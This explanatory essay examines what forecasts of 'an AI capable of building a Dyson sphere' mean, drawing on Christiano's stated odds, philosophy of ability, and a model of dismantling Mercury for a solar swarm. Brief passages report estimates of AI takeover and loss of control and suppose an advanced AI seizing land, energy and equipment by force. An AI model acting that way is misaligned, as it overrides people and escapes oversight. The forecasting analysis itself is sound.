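# Being able to build a Dyson sphere and building one: how to read forecasts of AI capability

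## What is being predicted when someone dates "an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere"?

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and turns much of its light into usable power. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 as something astronomers might look for, since its waste heat would reveal the civilisation that built it. Humanity has built no part of one. AI forecasters now also use it to stand for roughly the largest engineering project possible in one solar system. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that anyone who follows debates about AI will encounter the claim that the world will have nanotechnology, Dyson swarms and spacecraft that move at close to the speed of light a few years after machines take over AI research.

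In October 2023, in the interview *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano by when there would be an AI "capable of building a Dyson sphere". Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people intend, and by then headed the Alignment Research Center, which studies the same problem. He put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The rest of the interview makes it doubtful that these are the odds that collectors will surround the Sun by those dates, or the odds that a clever enough program will exist by then.

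### The structure and its scale

Dyson had in mind a very large number of separate solar collectors, each in its own orbit, which together catch much of the Sun's output. This is called a Dyson swarm. Few people who take the idea seriously mean a solid shell, because no known material could withstand the loads on one and gravity would not keep it centred. The Sun's pull on one side of a uniform shell exactly cancels its pull on the other, so after a small nudge the shell would drift until it struck the Sun. A swarm delivers power from the first collector onward, and it has no definite point of completion unless somebody decides in advance what share of the sunlight counts as enough.

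The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, around one part in nine thousand of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A full swarm would therefore supply about twenty trillion times the power people use today. Growing that much takes 44 doublings.

### Dated probabilities and capability milestones

A probability "by" a date covers every year up to that date. Christiano's pair therefore puts 15% on the years before 2030, 25% on the 2030s, and the remaining 60% on some later time or never. He thought the milestone more likely than not to still be unmet in 2040, so 2040 is not his predicted date. If 2030 arrives without the milestone, that won't make him wrong, since he gave that outcome an 85% chance.

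Forecasters have had trouble with this before. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that they did not know when anyone would build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the cognitive work humans do). They wrote that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

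"An AI capable of building a Dyson sphere" is a capability milestone, a forecast event defined by what an AI could do, whether or not anyone has had it do so. Some capability milestones come with a usable test. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder", which arrives when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone can be reached without any layoffs, and one can test for it by asking the company's managers which they would choose. There is no comparable test for a Dyson sphere, because no one has ever had the option of commissioning one.

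*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that people mean different things when they give AI timelines. Its list separates the time until an AI system has particular capabilities from the time until some impact in the physical world. Patel's question combined the two, since it was about a capability but measured it by a physical impact of the most extreme kind.

### What Christiano attached his numbers to

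Before giving any number, Christiano said the wording was slightly odd, because a Dyson sphere is "sort of a property of a civilization" and depends on a lot of physical infrastructure. A program can translate a page more or less alone, but no program, however clever, can capture a star's output alone. He then supplied a definition in terms of energy, something like a billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth, which is nearly half of what the Sun emits. He gave the 15% and the 40% after that, warning that they were six or nine months old and that he had not revisited them.

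That defines an industry, but Patel's follow-up was about software. He asked why Christiano's dates were later than those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected that AI would soon pass for a well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Christiano asked which figure Patel thought was too low, describing it as the chance "by 2030 for Dyson sphere". He placed himself between two poles in the discussion. AI systems were improving so quickly, he said, that it was hard to say what they could not do. But the feat also required industrialisation by roughly a factor of a billion from today, and he said nobody knew whether technology could develop that fast.

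The figure of a billion is imprecise. Christiano first gave it as a multiple of the sunlight reaching Earth, and for that it is about right. But a billion times present energy use would be only about one twenty-thousandth of the Sun's output. The imprecision hardly matters in a conversational remark, but it suggests that little of the forecast rests on a calculation about construction.

Christiano said that for a Dyson sphere by 2030, AI would probably have to be doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview, or between late 2026 and late 2027. Patel remarked that this left about two years between AI taking over human cognitive labour and the sphere. Christiano accepted a couple of years, and thought that might be on the long end among the people Patel had interviewed. The length of the gap depended on the starting point, because AI labour would command high wages relative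 to human labour well before AI could do literally everything a human can. Measured from when AI could do everything, he thought the gap was more like weeks or months.

Going from present energy use to a full swarm in two years would require the energy supply to double every sixteen or seventeen days. Either Christiano thought there was a real chance of industrial growth that fast, or he used "capable" to mean a stage some way short of a finished swarm. He did not say which he meant, and Patel did not ask.

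Most of the reasoning behind the percentages concerned a more immediate question, whether AI would replace human workers. Christiano imagined a model with about a hundred thousand times the effective training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He gave a 50% chance that such a model would be smart enough in all the relevant ways. He then halved that to 25% to account for what he called "schlep", the tedious work of gathering data and changing workflows before a smart system is useful in a job. He wanted to go somewhat lower still, because people might slow the technology down on purpose, deploy it badly, or fail to produce a model of that size within three or four years.

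Patel pressed Christiano on how this fit with 40% by 2040. Christiano replied that all the numbers were "pretty made up" and that the 40% probably dated from before he had seen GPT-4, perhaps from before ChatGPT. If he rebuilt the Dyson sphere forecast from his two factors of one half, he would get something like 60% by 2040, which would change the forecast from "probably not by 2040" to "probably". He had no idea which of the two figures he would endorse on reflection.

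Near the end of the three-hour conversation, Patel asked Christiano how his timelines had changed, and Christiano used other names for the milestone in his answer. In 2011 he had expected no "insane AI" within ten years, and then a chance that settled at around 1% a year. In 2016 he ruled it out for five years and gave it 1 or 2% a year after that. By 2019 he gave "crazy AI" about 10% by 2030 and 25 to 30% by 2040. He added his new figures of 15% and 40% to this series as if the event had been the same throughout, and said the 40% should probably be higher.

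### Neither a finished swarm nor a clever program

Christiano's forecast is too imprecise to quote as a 40% prediction that a Dyson sphere will exist by 2040. He was answering a question about capability, he set aside no time for construction beyond the factor of a billion, and he was willing to treat the result as another forecast of "crazy AI". Some evidence still supports the literal reading, in which he was forecasting a swarm in orbit. He spoke of a "2030 Dyson sphere", defined it by energy, and counted slow deployment as a reason to doubt the early dates.

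The opposite reading, that the prediction is about a program able to design a Dyson sphere, fits Christiano's forecast less well. Such a program might exist in a world with few robots and no mines off Earth. If design alone counted, Christiano would have had no reason to worry about a billionfold industrialisation, or about how long it takes to fit AI into jobs. He made a similar distinction in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he assumed that human-level AGI would need cheap human-like bodies before it could match human physical labour, and said that he tends to think instead about AI with a certain economic impact.

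Christiano most likely meant something in between, the chance that by the given date AI and the industry it runs will have grown enough to put a Dyson sphere within reach. That is vague, but the conversation probably doesn't support a more precise reading. We can be more confident that his probability of AI doing human jobs by 2040 was at least the 40% he gave for the sphere, because on his account AI has to be doing those jobs before the sphere is possible.

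### How the numbers travelled

Patel's own summary of the episode left out the event being predicted. It listed why Christiano has "relatively modest timelines (40% by 2040, 15% by 2030)" as a topic, followed by the world after AGI. A reader would naturally assume the percentages were for AGI, and so think Christiano gave it a lower probability than he did. The word "modest" also fits this reading, because it would be an odd description of a 15% chance of enclosing the Sun within seven years. Podcast directories, including Global Player, reprinted the summary unchanged. A Manifold betting market based on the numbers, *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?*, did name the event, and traders there soon asked what "capable" meant.

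Christiano's later public figures concern other events. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) he wrote that AI able to fully automate AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He also estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. In a footnote, he says that such numbers express his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he does not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. Two months later he returned to the podcast and gave two more figures in a second episode titled *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

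| When Christiano gave it | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, as he recalled it in 2023 | "Crazy AI" | 10% by 2030, 25–30% by 2040 |
| October 2023 | An AI capable of building a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence, if development does not slow | about 1 in 3 within one year |
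| November 2026 | AI takeover | about 10% within one year |

15% appears twice, for periods that end within months of each other in late 2029. Without the middle column, the two entries would look like one forecast that Christiano had kept for three years.

The two figures from the November 2026 interview show the gap between being able to do something and doing it. Christiano used "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of controlling. Patel's introduction describes it as powerful enough to overthrow the government, and takeover means that it actually does so. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence at about one in three and the chance of takeover at about one in ten, but the estimates rest on different conditions, so the difference between them is not a clean measure of the gap. The first assumes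 that nobody slows down, and he put the takeover risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026) also reported this higher estimate in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and wrote that Christiano's reasons for alarm included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

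Christiano did not derive a new Dyson sphere date from the new figure. A reader who did so by adding the couple of years he mentioned in 2023 would get roughly one chance in three by late 2029, about double the old 15%. But he mentioned the two years in passing, and he counted them from AI that does human jobs, a lower bar than superintelligence. The calculation would also leave unclear whether the date referred to the start of construction, the end of it, or a time when somebody could begin but had not.

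## What does "capable" mean for a task nobody has done?

The date in a Dyson sphere forecast can refer to any of several stages of the project, because people call it "within reach" at more than one of them. Five stages are enough to sort most such claims.

| Stage | Definition | Evidence of having reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Known physics allows the thing and some route to it | A worked design, or something similar in nature |
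| Know-how | A person, organisation or AI could design the thing in full and direct the work, given the equipment | Detailed plans that survive expert criticism, and working versions of the difficult parts |
| Means | Someone controls the machines, energy and materials, or enough of them to make the rest in the time allowed | An inventory of equipment that runs |
| Decision | Someone with the means commits them, and work starts | Contracts, spending, broken ground |
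| Completion | The thing meets a standard that somebody set in advance | A measurement against that standard |

Everything after know-how is execution, and the time from know-how to completion is the execution lag. The stages can overlap. When President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in 1961, the country had no rocket that could manage it, and NASA still had a lot to learn. But American industry could supply what was missing by Kennedy's deadline, the end of the decade. If the deadline had been the end of 1961, the country would have lacked the means.

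Possibility is the easiest stage to establish. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) uses exploratory engineering to study how a civilisation might spread between galaxies. This method works out from known physics what people could build, without claiming that anyone will build it or when. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that showing that a machine is possible is "the easy part", and that estimating when, how and whether anyone could make it is much harder. One of their cases is a design for a molecular assembler, a self-copying machine that would weigh less than a bacterium. Bacteria copy themselves at a scale not much larger, so the idea isn't absurd, but Armstrong and Sandberg knew of no engineering pathway to one.

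Know-how without means is harder to illustrate, because some problems in a design appear only when someone builds the parts. NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory that would build copies of itself is close to an example. If the design was sound, NASA knew how to make such a factory but had none of the equipment on the Moon to do it. Japan is the usual example of means without a decision. It has tonnes of separated plutonium, the engineers and the rockets, but its governments have for decades chosen not to build a nuclear weapon. The United States did decide to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, but never finished it. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after contractors had bored more than twenty kilometres of tunnel.

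### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers have long argued about the word "can", mostly because of its bearing on free will. They distinguish the general ability to do something from the specific ability to do it here and now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) uses the example of a tennis player. When she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has both the general and the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability.

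Know-how is close to a general ability, and adding the means makes it a specific one. Know-how and general ability aren't quite the same, though, as another case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A retired ski instructor is no longer fit enough to ski but can still teach others how. Most people would say that the instructor still knows how to ski but has lost the ability. An AI that could write every instruction for a Dyson swarm, but had no factories to carry them out, would be in a similar position. Some philosophers reply that the instructor still has the ability because he would succeed in suitable circumstances. For a Dyson swarm, those circumstances would have to include enough equipment to mine a planet.

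*Ifs and Cans* (Austin, 1956) discusses an example from the philosopher Nowell-Smith that separates ability from opportunity. A man read *Persuasion* in bed last night. He could have read *Emma* instead, but he could not have read *Werther*, because he knows no German. To show that he could have read *Emma*, we have to show that he has read similar books often enough to rule out a fluke, and that nothing prevented him last night, such as the lack of a copy in the house.

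Austin then points out that adding "if" changes what "could have" implies. Anyone who says that the man could have read *Emma* implies that he had the chance. Anyone who says that he could have read it if there had been a copy in the house implies that there was no copy, and therefore that he could not have read it as things stood. Similarly, someone who says "by 2040 an AI could build a Dyson sphere if it had the factories" is forecasting know-how and conceding that the means may be missing. Anyone who repeats the claim without the "if" turns it into a forecast of both know-how and means.

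### Would it succeed if it tried?

We can define the ability to do something nobody has tried by what would happen if someone did try. This is a natural approach, known as the conditional analysis of ability: someone can do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. It suits forecasters because it separates being able to do something from deciding to do it. A government that never mines Mercury might still be capable of it. But the analysis has well-known counterexamples in both directions.

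The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a counterexample from Keith Lehrer. A man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would succeed in taking one from the bowl if he chose to, so he passes the test, but he is unable to take one because he can't bring himself to choose it. Something similar could be true of an AI whose developers had trained it so thoroughly against grabbing resources that nothing would make it try, or of a parliament that could pay for a project but could never agree to vote the money. For forecasting, it is simplest to treat these obstacles as affecting the decision rather than the capability, so long as the forecaster says so. Otherwise one person will call the AI capable and another will call it incapable, even though they agree about what it would do.

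Austin gives a counterexample in the other direction. He misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He tried in fine conditions and missed, so it is false that he would have succeeded if he had tried. He concludes that a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion". A defender of the conditional analysis can answer that the golfer lacked the specific ability on that occasion but kept the general one. A hundred more putts would show how good he is. A Dyson swarm might get one serious attempt in a century, and if it failed, observers would have trouble telling bad luck from lack of ability. A single success can mislead too, as in the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't do it again.

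One response is to define ability by a success rate. Romy Jaster has defended the view that someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Other philosophers treat abilities as dispositions, like a glass's disposition to break when struck, but Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis. The success rate is the most useful of these ideas for forecasting because a forecaster can put a number on it. For example, "capable" could mean that four out of five attempts would succeed. The forecaster still has to say which situations are relevant, including whether the AI starts with a fleet of mining robots.

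### Harding and Sharadin's account of AI capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to AI. They consider a model able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for picking words from the model's probabilities, and any other software around the model. Being "directed at the task" takes the place of trying, and it doesn't require the model to have intentions.

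This condition rules out coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin propose to test for this by varying the question. A model that is adding will change its answer if the user changes 23 to 24, but not if the user replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test, counts successes among the rest, and repeats this under several sets of background conditions. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set, it has the capability.

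No one can run this procedure on a Dyson sphere, because it needs many versions of the task and there is only one Sun. Harding and Sharadin accept that some capabilities, such as making novel scientific discoveries, may never have a ready-made test, and that people usually judge untested capabilities from performance on other tasks. An evaluator could have an AI design collectors, run an automated mine in a desert, or get a small factory to make a copy of itself. The more closely these tests resemble the real job, the more we could learn from them. Harding and Sharadin use the example of a man who says he can spot forged Ming vases. Testing him on vases from another dynasty is informative only if the two kinds are similar enough. A factory that copied itself once in Nevada would be some evidence that the AI could build a swarm, but small faults could build up over the 44 doublings that a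 full swarm requires.

The phrase "some set of background conditions" causes a bigger problem. In an arithmetic test, an evaluator can try many prompts without harm. But for a Dyson sphere, the background conditions include the mines, factories and launchers, so the evaluator could assume that Mercury is fully equipped. A model would then count as capable if it could direct equipment that nobody has, even though this shows only know-how. Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as the mathematical function that scores possible next words. They note that a model that only produces text can do only what text can accomplish, which for a Dyson sphere means instructing the builders rather than building it.

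Harding and Sharadin also describe a narrower kind of capability, which depends on the conditions a model will meet in use. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability to write such things but lacks that ability as deployed. The similar question for a Dyson sphere is what an AI could do in 2030 with the mines, power stations and rockets of 2030. That question has much more bearing on when a swarm might exist. Harding and Sharadin leave the question of what people can do with a model to other work. If a Dyson sphere is a property of a civilisation, as Christiano said, then the relevant capability is probably that of a whole civilisation using AI.

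### A small mine on Mercury

In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg thought it perfectly plausible that a major government could already set up a small mining operation on Mercury. The mine would launch material into orbit, where a factory would turn it into solar collectors. They saw no fundamental technological barrier, but they expected the project to be expensive and thought nobody was likely to attempt it.

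Such a mine is clearly possible. Sunlight is much stronger on Mercury than on Earth, and a kilogram of rock needs only about nine megajoules to escape the planet's gravity, roughly what a household oven uses in an hour or two.

The know-how is less certain. No spacecraft has landed on Mercury intact, and nobody has refined metal from rock anywhere beyond Earth. Nobody yet has a plan engineers could follow, even though there is no fundamental barrier. A government would probably get one if it paid for several years of design work and testing.

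Whether a major government has the means to build a Dyson sphere depends on what we count as means. It has no mining equipment on Mercury and no factory in orbit around the planet, but it has money, launch sites and contractors, and might be able to use them to build both within twenty years or so. Armstrong and Sandberg's "could" is justified only if we count the money as means.

As for the decision, no government has started in the thirteen years since they wrote. If the standard were a working collector, the project would be complete when the factory delivered one, but that would still be a long way from a Dyson sphere. A square kilometre of collector would cover about one part in forty quadrillion of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, so a finished mine would supply only part of the means for a swarm.

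A forecaster in 2013 who agreed with Armstrong and Sandberg could have said that humanity was already capable of mining Mercury, and also that it might never do so. Both claims can be true, but only the second is a forecast of what will happen to Mercury.

### "Humanity is already capable, it just takes a long time"

One can reasonably use the same reasoning to argue that humanity is capable of building a Dyson sphere today and would just need a long time. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that scale alone doesn't make a project impossible for someone with enough time and energy, and equipment that can build more equipment. If humanity's energy supply grew by 2% a year without interruption, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,500 years.

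The problem is that too much else would count as a capability. The Roman Empire was capable of landing people on the Moon in this sense, because it too only needed a long time. Anyone with unlimited time and resources can learn whatever they don't know and already has the means. The only remaining requirement is that the task is physically possible, and a Dyson sphere has met that requirement since the Sun formed.

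Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, explains why two people can disagree about this without either being wrong. He argues that saying something can happen means it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. Lewis can speak Finnish and an ape can't, if the relevant facts are about the larynx and the nervous system. But he has never learned Finnish, so he can't speak it either when the relevant facts include his training.

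Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that speaking Finnish without having learned it involves no logical contradiction, so the test is too weak if "compatible" means logically compatible. A world with no mines off Earth in December 2029 and a full Dyson swarm in January 2030 involves no logical contradiction either. It is ruled out because machines cannot dig, move and assemble material that fast. A capability claim therefore needs a time limit, because without one the speed of the machines has no effect on whether it is true.

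The choice of time limit can change a forecast's date by decades, even if the forecaster's beliefs about the world stay the same. Suppose a forecaster believes that an all-out effort starting in 2030 would finish a swarm in 2060. If "capable" means able to finish within thirty years, the milestone arrives in 2030. If it means able to finish within two years, and the effort goes ahead as planned, the milestone arrives in 2058.

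A capability claim should also specify the resources available. The same AI might be able to start a swarm if it could use the world's steel, launch sites and power stations, but not with only what its developer owns. If the resources aren't specified, readers can't tell whether the forecaster has assumed that governments will cooperate. A usable claim would include the particular AI or civilisation, its starting resources, the standard it has to reach, the number of years it has, and its probability of success.

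### An AI that acquires its own resources

Someone might object that know-how and means can't be separated for a sufficiently advanced AI. We wouldn't say that a pianist can't play if she could buy a piano this afternoon. An AI that could do all human cognitive work could earn money, hire contractors and design robots that build more robots. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can automate any task they can perform, including building new factories. If acquiring resources is another such task, then an AI that knows how to build a Dyson sphere also knows how to get the resources for it, and it seems wrong to call the AI incapable because it doesn't have them yet.

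Such an AI could eventually acquire the factories it lacks, as the objection says, but this would take time even if it knew how to do every step. Machines have to dig and smelt the ore before anyone can use the metal, and the first spacecraft to orbit Mercury took more than six years to get there, though one with more fuel could go faster. The AI would also have to buy land, energy and equipment from people who might refuse to sell, or else take them by force.

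The distinction matters more the longer it takes to acquire the means, because a forecaster who confuses know-how with means will be wrong by that length of time. The error will be less than a year if acquiring the means takes only the weeks or months that Christiano suggested, but thirty years if it takes that long.

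## What would it take to build a Dyson swarm, and how long?

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson thought in thousands of years. The short paper was about where to look for aliens, so it needed only a rough argument that somebody could have enclosed a star. Dyson imagined taking Jupiter apart and spreading its 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms around the Sun at twice Earth's distance. The layer would be two or three metres thick, because he wanted living space as well as power. The work would take about 10³⁷ joules, as much as the Sun emits in 800 years. Industry that grew by 1% a year would be a trillion times larger after about 3,000 years, which Dyson called "quite short". He added that he wasn't arguing that any of this would happen in our own solar system.

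The 800-year figure assumes the Sun's whole output, which nobody can use until the sphere exists. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for such objects in infrared satellite data, calls this a bootstrap problem. Its guess is that construction would probably take much longer than a thousand years. For comparison, it mentions cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took between 100 and 1,000 years to build.

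Armstrong and Sandberg avoid the problem by starting with a much smaller planet and using finished collectors to power the rest of the work. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would be 3.92 kilograms per square metre. That is about a five-hundredth of what Dyson allowed, but it is still enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

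### Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

The model starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They power a mine and a mass driver, an electric track that throws rock into space. Machines turn the rock into collectors and move them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that one third of the sunlight's energy remains after collection, conversion and beaming, and that a tenth of this power goes into launching. They also assume that half of the planet's material is fit for collectors, and that a load of rock takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbits.

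From these figures we can work out how much new collector each existing square kilometre pays for.

| Step | For each square kilometre of collector |
|---|---|
| Sunlight at Mercury's distance | 9.0 gigawatts |
| Useful power, at one third | 3.0 gigawatts |
| Power for launching, at one tenth of that | 0.30 gigawatts |
| Rock launched, at 9 megajoules per kilogram | 33 kilograms a second, or 1.05 million tonnes a year |
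| Usable half of the rock | 530,000 tonnes a year |
| New collector, at 3.92 kilograms per square metre | about 135 square kilometres a year |

The other nine tenths of the power provides about 80 megajoules to process each kilogram of rock. Making a kilogram of steel from ore on Earth takes around 20 megajoules, so this is ample for iron mirrors. Solar cells would take much more.

In its first five years, then, one square kilometre pays for about 670 more. None of them work yet, because of the five-year delay, so the power supply stays flat until the first ones arrive. After that the growth becomes smoother, and eventually settles at a constant rate. If A is the area of working collectors, the area added per year depends on the area that was working five years earlier:

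dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

If A grows exponentially at a rate g, this becomes g = 135 × e^(−5g), which gives g ≈ 0.98 per year. The area then doubles every eight and a half months. As a check, growth at that pace multiplies the area by about 137 in five years, so the area five years ago was 1/137 of today's. Each square kilometre of that earlier area now adds 135 square kilometres per year, so new area is being added at a rate of 135/137, or 98%, of today's area per year.

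The full sphere has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. With the inputs as stated, the last rock would leave Mercury after nearly 36 years. Armstrong and Sandberg give 31 years and 85 days but don't show the equation they used. We get within about three months of their figure if we assume the machines sort the rock on the ground and launch only the usable half. Each square kilometre then provides the energy for about 270 more per year, and the doubling time falls to seven and a half months. They may have made the same assumption, and we use it for the remaining numbers.

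In both versions, the 31 or 36 years cover only the disassembly of Mercury. The swarm is complete five years later, because the last load of material still has to be made into collectors. With a 31-year disassembly, the swarm therefore takes about 36 years.

Nearly all of the visible change comes late. In year 15, about halfway through, the working collectors would cover about 900,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Nigeria and about two parts in a hundred billion of the sphere. Anyone judging the project by its progress at that point would reasonably conclude that it had failed. In year 30, the collectors would still cover less than a thousandth of the sphere. Armstrong and Sandberg found that most of the mass leaves Mercury in the last four years, and in this reconstruction the share is about 99%.

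### The five years are a delay

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued online that building a Dyson swarm within eight years would not violate the laws of physics. He recalled the model as having a thirty-year total and a five-year doubling time. He suggested that a six-month doubling time might cut the total to three years, and a one-month doubling time to six months. He thought one month was plausible for very advanced industry, since grass doubles about that fast and a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars each year. Other forum writers have also described the five-year figure as the doubling time.

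But going from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes 55 doublings. (Section one counted 44 because it started from humanity's present energy use, which is far more than one square kilometre provides.) If each doubling took five years, the sphere would take about 275 years. A real six-month doubling time would give 28 years, and a one-month doubling time would give four and a half. A commenter in another discussion counted doublings from a colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month, and correctly got about four years.

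Kokotajlo's suggestion makes more sense if he meant shortening the delay between mining the rock and switching on the collector. Even then, the total construction time doesn't fall in proportion to that delay.

| Delay | Doubling time | Mercury gone after | Swarm complete after | 31 years scaled in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7½ months | 31½ years | 36½ years | 31 years |
| 2 years | 3½ months | 15 years | 17 years | 12½ years |
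| 1 year | 2 months | 8½ years | 9½ years | 6 years |
| 6 months | 5 weeks | 5 years | 5½ years | 3 years |
| 1 month | 9 days | 16 months | 17 months | 6 months |

Scaling in proportion is too optimistic because energy also limits growth. A square kilometre of collector takes more than a day to collect the energy needed to launch another, however fast the factories are. Even with no manufacturing delay, building the swarm would take about seven weeks.

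Kokotajlo was still right about the direction, and his eight years don't seem absurd compared with the table's figures. Armstrong and Sandberg chose the five-year delay to be cautious, and note that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, a talk about the same calculation, Armstrong (2018) said that people who could do this at all would do it in "15 years or less". In the model, that corresponds to a delay of about two years. If Christiano's couple of years from AI labour to a Dyson sphere meant a complete swarm, the delay would have to be about seven weeks, and the first square kilometre would have to be running on Mercury at the start. Refining, manufacturing and the journey would all have to fit into those seven weeks, which is little more than half of one Mercury orbit.

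### How wrong the inputs could be

Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details don't matter much as long as the feedback works, and the model supports this. If each square kilometre of collector powered the construction of a tenth as much new collector as they assume, dismantling Mercury would take 50 years instead of 31. Because growth is exponential, even a hundredth as much would only roughly triple the time, to a little under a century.

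The energy budget may contain an error of about that size. Rock that leaves Mercury starts out in the plane of Mercury's orbit, moving around the Sun at about 48 kilometres a second, but a swarm that catches all of the sunlight needs collectors in orbits tilted at every angle. Changing direction at that speed takes about 1.1 gigajoules per kilogram on average, over a hundred times the energy needed to escape from Mercury. If the mass drivers had to supply all of that energy, disassembly would take about a century.

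Very thin mirrors could avoid most of this by using the pressure of sunlight to steer, as solar sails do. A half-millimetre sheet of iron is so heavy that steering it this way would take centuries. Armstrong and Sandberg expected most of the collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held in place by struts. Their figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre comes from spreading half of Mercury's mass over the collector, and the design may need far less.

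### The heat objection

A more serious problem is that all this power ends up on one small planet. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay that takes the model as its starting point, asks how hot the surface would get. A planet in balance has to radiate heat as fast as it receives it, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a perfectly black surface radiates:

P = σAT⁴, so T = (P / σA)^(1/4)

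Here P is the power in watts, A the surface area in square metres, T the temperature in kelvins and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Mercury's surface area is about 7.4 × 10¹³ square metres. If the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts turned to heat on Mercury, the planet's surface would reach about 97,000 K. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 K. The most heat-resistant solid known melts at around 4,000 K, so mines and mass drivers would fail long before Mercury reached 97,000 K.

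The figure of 97,000 K is too high for this model, because the five-year delay means that most of the collectors start working only after Mercury has gone. When the last rock leaves, about 0.35% of the swarm is running and delivers around 4 × 10²³ watts. If all of that became heat on the planet, the surface would reach about 18,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan could also move the refining into orbit, so that Mercury received only the launching power. But if the mass drivers wasted a tenth of it as heat, the surface would still be at about 5,700 K, which is about as hot as the Sun's surface.

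Faster construction makes the heat problem worse. With a one-month delay, much more of the swarm is running by the time the last rock leaves, and the calculation that gave 18,000 K now gives about 42,000 K. The heat limit is therefore a bigger problem for the forum arguments for a swarm in a year or two than for the 31-year model.

If the builders keep their equipment below a safe temperature, they can use only as much power as the planet can radiate away, so the exponential growth stops. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* assumes that for every joule used to lift rock, another becomes heat. On that assumption, the time needed to lift the whole planet depends very strongly on how hot the equipment can run.

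| Surface temperature | What happens at that temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids melt | about 50 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | about 170 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt | about 850 years |
| 1,000 K | Most of the surface stays solid | about 13,600 years |

In the essay's model, the heat limit does not affect growth until around two decades into the project, when it becomes the main constraint.

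Some critics online made the stronger claim that the model breaks the second law of thermodynamics. I think they are wrong about this, though the equipment would still melt. They correctly argued that no arrangement of mirrors can heat a target above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K. But the collectors turn sunlight into electricity and send that on as microwaves or laser light, losing most of the energy as waste heat along the way. Electricity can heat things well above 5,800 K, as laboratories routinely do. Sandberg replied along these lines, and also accepted that waste heat was a real difficulty that could slow any mining concentrated in one place.

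### Ways round the heat

Storing the heat inside the planet won't work for long. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that, at full swarm power, all of Mercury would melt within hours even if the heat spread evenly. Rock conducts heat too slowly for that to happen.

Asteroids are more promising because they have little gravity to overcome, and many small bodies have much more surface to radiate heat from than one large body of the same mass. But the swarm in the model has about seventy times the mass of the entire asteroid belt, which is about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. The builders can switch to asteroids only if they make the collectors much lighter.

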